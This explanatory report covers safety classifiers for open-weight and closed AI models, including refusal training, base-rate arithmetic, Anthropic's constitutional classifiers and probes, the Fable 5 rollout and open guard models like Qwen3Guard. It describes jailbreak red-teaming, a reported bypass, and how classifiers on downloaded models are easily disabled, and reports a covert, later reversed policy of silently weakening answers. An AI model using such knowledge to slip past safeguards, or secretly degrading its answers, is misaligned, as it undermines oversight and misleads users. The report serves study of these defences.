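# Safety classifiers in open-weight AI models and competition with closed laboratories

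## What open weights and safety classifiers are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. A safety classifier is a separate system that reads a request to a model, or the model's answer, and labels it as allowed or dangerous. Classifiers are best known for their use with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Anthropic, for example, uses them to screen traffic to its strongest models. Developers of open-weight models, most of the leading ones Chinese, have begun to offer comparable safeguards. Whether these can be as effective depends largely on what the download includes.

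### Weights and what a download allows

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The weights then stay fixed, and the program uses them to compute an answer to each request. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to the habit of declining certain requests, is stored in the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) single out the weights because producing them is the expensive part of the work and because anyone who wants to repurpose a model needs them.

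A model's list of weights can be very long. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which is easy enough to store but takes many expensive chips to run. Smaller models need much less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best scores at each level of hardware on a common index of model ability. The best score on a single server is about ten points below the top score, and the best on a single graphics chip is about twenty-three points below it.

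Someone who has the weights can run the model on hardware they control, which is called self-hosting. This takes the model outside the developer's app and programming interface and lets a firm keep its data to itself (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and share the altered version. Customers can use Amazon's Ergo through Bedrock, the company's hosted service, or download the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository for such files, and run them on their own machines (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). The main difference between the two options is who operates the computer and therefore sees the requests.

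With a closed model, the developer or its licensed host always operates the computer that runs it. The operator can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and repair or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because downloaded copies would remain even if it stopped offering the file. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

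### Open weights and open source

Companies and newspapers often call these models "open source". According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the phrase mostly means open weights when applied to AI. The Open Source Initiative's stricter standard, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires the parameters, the code that prepared the data and trained the system, and all the training data that the developer may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. When its volunteers tested models against the definition, a few research models passed, including Pythia and OLMo, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the definition requires. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert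 (2026) places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway between open-weight and fully open models, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

The distinction matters in practice because someone who has only the weights cannot look up what the developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't document how much data they filtered.

Some open-weight models come with licence conditions. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, and OpenAI's gpt-oss uses the similar Apache 2.0. According to Lambert, Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Some other licences forbid certain uses. Courts have tested few of these terms. Özcan and colleagues doubt that they restrain users much, and cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's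 models although the licence prohibited it. A licence also doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the model.

### Who releases them

Four Chinese developers come up most often. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series, and Alibaba makes the large Qwen family. Outside China, the French company Mistral has released open weights since 2023. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December 2026. Nvidia sells chips, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes its Nemotron models as a bet that customisable models will raise demand for its hardware and software.

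Chinese models dominate use where it can be measured. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. These figures exclude self-hosted use. The best open-weight models are also close to the closed ones in ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by about three months and Ergo by about six.

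### Three places for a safeguard

Developers can put a safeguard into the weights, around the model, or into the choice of training data.

In refusal training, a developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on examples in which the right response to certain requests is to decline. This training changes the model's weights, so every downloaded copy has the same tendency to refuse. But anyone who has the weights can train them again, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists undoing earlier safety training among the things that malicious users do with open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to reveal the damage.

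A safety classifier is a separate program that screens the text passing between the user and the main model, without changing the main model's weights. Many classifiers are themselves language models trained for the task, called guard models. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user gets it. The classifier typically produces a score for how dangerous the text looks, and the operator chooses a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the service may block the exchange, send it to a weaker model (a fallback), or hold it for a person to review.

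Data filtering happens first. Before training, the developer searches the training text for material on, for example, dangerous pathogens and removes it so that the model never learns it. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then add it, rather than just undo the model's training to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as the state of the art for models that must stay benign after strangers have modified them, but adds that researchers do not yet know which capabilities it works for. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of text related to biological threats, filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training required.

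A classifier placed around an open-weight model works only if the person or company running the model also runs the classifier. Requests to Ergo on Amazon's hosted service pass through whatever filters Amazon has installed, while a downloaded copy has only the filters its operator installs, which may be none. Casper and colleagues think it is very valuable for developers to publish good classifiers with the weights, but they add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. They leave such filters out of their list of research problems specific to open-weight models because a safeguard that the user can switch off raises none.

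Classifiers can still be useful on open-weight models. A bank that hosts a model for its customers has good reason to run one, because the bank is concerned about misuse by customers, who cannot turn it off. The classifier fails when the person running the model is also the person who wants to misuse it. How much that matters depends on who the misusers are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies the highly motivated few as the concern. Safeguards against the gravest harms most need to stop those few.

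### Measuring a classifier

Suppose, then, that somebody does run the classifier. How good is it? Three numbers are needed, and people often confuse them.

- The **detection rate** is the share of dangerous items that the classifier flags. Machine-learning papers usually call it recall.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are dangerous.

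The first two describe how the classifier treats each kind of item. Precision depends on something else as well, namely how common dangerous items are in the traffic, which statisticians call the base rate. If a fraction *p* of requests is dangerous, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier detects 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Both figures sound excellent. The classifier catches 95 of the 100 dangerous requests, but it also flags 0.5% of the other 999,900, which is about 5,000. Of every 54 alarms, roughly one is real. Now let the developer cut the false-positive rate to a tenth, 0.05%, and leave the detection rate where it was:

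| Invented example: 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous | 0.5% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 16% |

Even with the better classifier, five out of six alarms are false. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to lower the false-positive rate to about one in 10,500 harmless requests. Catching more of the dangerous requests would hardly help, because harmless requests outnumber them by almost ten thousand to one. A classifier that caught all 100 dangerous requests at the original 0.5% false-positive rate would raise only five more true alarms, against 5,000 false ones, and its precision would still be about 2%.

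The same arithmetic shows why test results can mislead. If a laboratory tests the first classifier on a set in which half the requests are dangerous, precision comes out at about 99.5%, even though the classifier is the same. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a very poor guide to precision on live traffic. The detection rate and the false-positive rate can carry over, provided that the test items resemble what users really send. Comparing two classifiers by detection rate alone also makes no sense, since an operator can raise that rate by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

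False alarms become the main drawback of screening for rare harms because each one gives a harmless user a refusal or a weaker model's answer, or has a member of staff spend time reading an innocent conversation. They also affect some users more than others. The Singapore Consensus notes that some laboratory protocols in biology serve both benign and harmful experiments, so a classifier that looks for biological danger will tend to flag biologists' harmless requests. To extend the invented example, if 10,000 of the million requests come from working biologists, and half of the 5,000 false alarms fall on them, the service wrongly flags a quarter of their requests, compared with 0.5% of requests overall.

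Data filtering can remove harmless documents, just as a classifier can block harmless requests. Casper and colleagues report that one filtering method designed to remove hazardous biology also removed many benign documents. The model loses knowledge as a result, and the developer makes that tradeoff once for everyone who downloads it. With a classifier around the model, whoever runs it has to deal with wrongly blocked requests day to day. If customers complain about refusals, a company that hosts the model itself can raise the threshold or remove the classifier without asking the developer.

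## How closed laboratories use classifiers on their models

Anthropic's strongest models are closed, so every request passes through the company's classifiers, and customers cannot remove them without its consent.

### One request, step by step

When a programmer asks Claude Opus 5.5, a model available to the general public, to fix a program and attaches the code, classifiers check the message and everything else the model reads, including attached files, web search results and the model's memory. Text the programmer didn't type can therefore cause a flag, according to Anthropic's support page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5. The screening continues while the model writes, so the service can stop an answer partway through.

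Most requests cause no flag, and Opus 5.5 answers them. When a classifier flags a request, the app usually switches to a less capable Claude model, notifies the user, and labels the answer with that model's name. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may cause a second flag because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses at a flag so that they can reword the message.

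When a classifier is triggered, businesses that build Claude into their software through the API get a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves. The model's own refusals arrive in the same form, so Anthropic includes the classifier's category in the response to let businesses tell the two apart.

If a biology, distillation or model-development classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges the customer. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, since an attacker who tries thousands of variants pays for each, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point, which implies that false positives are more common in that category.

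### What the classifiers cover

The classifiers look for four kinds of request, and what happens when they detect one depends on the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, handles cybersecurity and biology requests. The table's entries for the other two categories come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1.

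| Category | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model answers (Fable 5.1) | Opus 5 answers | No classifier |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers (Fable 5.1) | Outright block | Outright block |

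The cybersecurity classifiers flag requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) and to do penetration testing, in which a security specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission. They also flag searches for flaws in compiled programs, but allow searches through source code because programmers need them to fix their own software. The biology classifiers flag dual-use work, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. The model-development category is narrower and includes the design of AI chips and the infrastructure for training across many machines.

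Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Opus classifiers screen for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which is valuable for training other models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it argued that a competitor could use distillation to copy dangerous capabilities and release them without safeguards. Such a classifier also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

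Falling back to a weaker model makes a request safer only if that model lacks the dangerous ability, so the rules differ even between models released only months apart. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 could not carry out the long biological research tasks it was worried Fable 5 could do, so Opus 5 answers biology questions itself. Opus 5.5 is more capable and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

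### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method on which Anthropic built these systems. The method was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. An untrained person who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that worked on only one of them would help much less.

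The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for permitted and forbidden content. In chemistry, for example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers of both kinds. The developer translates and rewords these examples and adds machine-written attacks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in different forms. Finally, the developer fine-tunes language models on the labelled examples to serve as classifiers. Including permitted content keeps the classifier from treating chemistry itself as dangerous. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain.

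Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier this way. After each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate rose too high, the service stopped the answer. Users could therefore read an answer as it appeared, without waiting for a check at the end.

To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success because a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged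 the answer.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so their result is weak evidence of how well the practical version would resist determined people. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

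### Cheaper checks: cascades and probes

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix the classifiers' weaknesses and reduce their cost. Further attacks had shown that the two classifiers were vulnerable because each saw only one side of the conversation, and an answer can look harmless without its question. The attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the last two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced capability less.

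The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers. The next change, meant to reduce computation, was a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger and more accurate classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the user sees a refusal only if the larger one also flags the exchange.

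The next saving came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A probe takes these numbers and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed *a*, so the probe adds almost no work. An earlier study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

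When a probe is trained to score an answer as it is generated, one odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. The labels are also too coarse, since "harmful" applies to a whole exchange even when its first half is harmless. To keep the probe from learning to flag harmless openings, the researchers made the training error depend mostly on the tokens it scored as most likely harmful.

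On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the best probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than either alone. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier, and decides those cases using a weighted average of the two scores.

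| System | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over some 1,700 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious one, defined as a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

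The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the other gains are less certain. Anthropic's reported 87% drop in the refusal rate, to 0.05%, is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live requests, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The robustness figures are based on very few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be one or none by chance roughly 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

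These tests all covered a narrow set of questions about weapons of mass destruction. When Anthropic extended the approach to most of biology and much of cybersecurity, false alarms became a far bigger problem.

### Fable 5, June to August 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it released a successor to the public as Claude Fable 5, with a full set of classifiers. It also gave vetted organisations of the same kind access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

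Anthropic said at launch that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch harmless requests. Flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation went to Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the company's early figures. Outside testers in a bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing.

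Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document that sets out the model's safety tests, that the model would also give deliberately weakened answers to requests that looked like frontier AI development. Users could not see this restriction, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling", and that the policy analyst Dean Ball said it strengthened the argument that safety was a cover for monopoly. Anthropic replied at first that the restriction avoided helping the actors most willing to break its terms.

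The critics had a good case even at 0.03%. Researchers who see a notice that their request fell back to a weaker model can object, report a false alarm or use another tool. Without a notice, they may unknowingly build on a weakened answer. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. It now sends these requests to a weaker model and tells the user.

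On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality immediately. It tested the researchers' findings and concluded that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models, including an open-weight one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

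The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a broader cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic warned that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Even at launch, Fable 5's classifiers had what Anthropic calls a safety margin. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless material.

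Programmers soon complained. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, an article on the technology news site it-daily, describes some who were sent to Opus 4.8 when they asked the model to find unused code. People writing in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, as did those whose files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both words are common in programming, and "unsafe" is a Rust keyword.

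These reports came largely from forums such as Reddit, where people with a problem are more likely to post, so they cannot be used to estimate how often false alarms occurred. Anthropic's 5% figure is also inconclusive because it predates the broader classifier and is an average over all users. The rate among systems programmers could be much higher.

Anthropic next revised its biology classifier, which at launch had blocked almost all biology questions, including many from patients and students. The new version, announced on 7 August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab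 results and symptoms now usually went through. Professional research questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to a fallback model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on dangerous material, but detection rates for the old and new classifiers would have been more informative.

Later versions reduced the interruptions further. In September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1's classifiers still triggered more readily than Opus 5's. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, including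 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Together, the two cybersecurity reductions would leave about a sixth of the original interventions, but this is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured them on different sets of products.

### Keeping conversations for 30 days

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many conversations or accounts. With Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic through other companies' clouds. It said it would use the data to detect complex attacks and reduce false alarms, but not to train new models. It also said it would log all human access to the data and, in almost all cases, delete the data after 30 days.

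The model itself does part of this later review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude reports, after each answer, whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the main model has already processed the conversation. With Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures are measured against the other classifier's labels, they leave out any misuse that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking users, but it is easier to tolerate here because the assessment comes after the answer and includes a priority score for human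 reviewers.

Many businesses had chosen Anthropic's services on the understanding that it would keep none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that safety monitoring now sat close to potential government visibility. Anthropic softened its data-retention rule in September. Under a new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers keep the data on cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention until the arrangement is ready. Automated safeguards can therefore continue without Anthropic holding the customer's data, although the company still decides how those safeguards work.

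### What a benchmark measures when another model answers

Fallback also made Fable 5 hard to test. Independent evaluators sent it standard questions and sometimes received answers from Opus 4.8, or none. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gives the rates that several evaluators encountered, which look very different from Anthropic's average.

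| Source | What it measured | Share affected by fallback or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index of ability | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

In a few subjects, the scores depended heavily on how the evaluator treated these cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. The choice made little difference in other subjects, so Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index fell by less than a quarter of a point, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

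The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions for 30 days under its retention rule. The tests use reasoning puzzles that the foundation keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

The right way to score such a model depends on the purpose. A customer wants to know how well the service works with its classifiers on, but someone judging how far AI has advanced needs the score of the model without them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. A comparison between open-weight models and Fable therefore reflects what the public can use but understates the capability of Anthropic's underlying model.

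### Other laboratories and vetted access

OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first check is a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation concerns biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first check instead looks for signs of an attempted jailbreak. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage. Google has worked on activation probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews evidence that a probe can serve as the first check before a language-model classifier, and that a developer can build a whole cascade from probes that use progressively more compute.

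Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem of dual-use work, because a security specialist and a criminal may send exactly the same request. To serve the specialist, the operator needs to know who is asking. Anthropic runs two verification programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved organisations models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and the Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biological research. Anthropic developed the biology programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants by September. Each programme loosens restrictions only in its own field, so the cybersecurity classifiers still apply to a verified biologist. Pogorelec reports that by November organisations could apply through the two programmes for access to Mythos.

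Anthropic's cybersecurity programme lets approved security teams use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but it does not include the newer Opus 5.5. Companies outside the programme can use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they do not get direct access to the model.

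## Open-weight classifiers that can be added to a model

Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, so a company that builds a service on an open-weight model has to find screening elsewhere. Several developers publish guard models that anyone can download and run beside the main model. The main difference between them is that some learn a fixed list of harms during training, while others apply rules that the operator writes.

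### A fixed list of harms

According to *TRACE* (2026), Meta established the approach in 2023 with Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 14,000 examples to sort requests and answers into fixed categories.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard uses the same approach, with about 1.19 million training examples. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all under the Apache 2.0 licence. The operator gives the classifier a conversation, and it returns a label for the last request or answer and the category of any harm. For answers, it also reports whether the main model refused.

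The list has nine categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and jailbreaks. The jailbreak category applies only to requests.

Earlier guard models usually labelled text as either safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Its developers trained a strict model and a lenient one by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then applied both to data that neither was trained on. They labelled an item controversial when the two models disagreed. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe.

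Much of the training data is synthetic. The researchers paired dangerous requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, so that the model would not learn to flag requests by their phrasing. They set the labels by a vote among other Qwen models. Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages and dialects, but thirteen languages supply 94% of the safety examples, and Chinese and English alone supply almost half. The wider coverage comes from the underlying Qwen3 model.

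Developers usually score guard models by F1, which combines precision *P* with the detection rate *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Like precision, F1 depends on the base rate, so a score from a test set with a high share of harmful items is a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

On seven English sets of requests, the 8B model averaged 90.0 out of 100, and the next best model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averaged 87.0. But Zhao and colleagues used the score from whichever mode did better on each set, and an operator has to choose one. In either mode alone, the 8B model averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's lead on English answers holds in both modes, with scores of 82 or higher against 79.9 for the next best model. The researchers warn that paraphrased or disguised requests may get past it, and that it may flag some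 cultural groups' harmless content too often because its labels reflect assumptions in the source data.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, is the closest open counterpart to Anthropic's method. Its developers wrote a constitution with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories, then generated a harmless version of every harmful subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. On the same seven sets, the 4B version averaged 92.0, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. HaloGuard screens only requests, so it can't evaluate them together with the model's responses. Attackers exploited the same limitation in Anthropic's first classifiers.

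### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The standard Qwen3Guard classifies finished text, so a service must either show users the main model's answer before it has been checked or make them wait until the whole answer has been written and checked. Alibaba therefore released a streaming version in the same three sizes, which scores the answer after every token.

The user's request goes to the main model and the guard model at the same time. The guard labels the request, and the operator's software decides whether to continue. The software then passes each new token of the answer to the guard, which computes

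*y* = softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is a normalised version of the guard's internal state after that token, *W* is a set of learned weights, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe. One odd token could cause a false alarm, so the system flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Unlike Anthropic's activation probes, which reuse the main model's calculations, this design needs a second network running throughout.

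Training it required labels for individual tokens, and people rarely agree on the exact word at which an answer becomes harmful. The researchers automated the job:

1. They cut a harmful answer off after a given token and had several language models write continuations.
2. The standard Qwen3Guard judged each completed answer. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
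3. A much larger Qwen model checked whether the text up to that point was already unsafe, without guessing what came next.
4. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token got the harmful label too.

The third step matters because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful direction, which would make innocent openings look guilty.

Streaming takes much less computation than repeatedly checking a partial answer. If an operator resubmits the whole text to the standard version after every 32 tokens, the guard processes 16,896 tokens for a 1,024-token answer, while the streaming version processes 1,024. Judging only the finished answer also takes little computation, but the service must then either delay the answer or show it unchecked.

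The loss in accuracy is modest for the larger models. The 8B version's average F1 on English answers falls from 83.9 to 81.1. The 0.6B version's average on multilingual requests falls further, from 74.8 to 64.4. A streaming classifier can't use the end of an answer to interpret its beginning, so it may misjudge a passage that quotes a harmful claim to refute it.

The classifier also takes time to detect harm. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and in about 86% of them the classifier's first flag fell in that sentence. For 569 outputs that included the main model's reasoning, which tends to be long and informal, it detected the harm within 128 tokens only about two-thirds of the time. That can be too late, since a leak of up to 128 tokens in Anthropic's 2025 trial was enough to make one report look like a successful jailbreak. A service can compensate for a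 short delay by holding back the newest text, which Alibaba's researchers tried with a 40-token buffer.

Streaming may not increase false alarms. *PGuard* (2026) compared the two 8B versions on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the streaming version appears to have flagged fewer of them, about 7.5% against 10.3%. A later design, StreamGuard, is meant to predict harm before it appears in the text. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), its developers trained StreamGuard on sampled continuations that Qwen3Guard had scored.

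### Rules written by the operator

A fixed list doesn't work well for every service. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that content that is fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers can be harmful on a mental-health platform. Changing a fixed list means retraining the model. Policy-reading classifiers avoid this retraining by taking the rules as part of their input.

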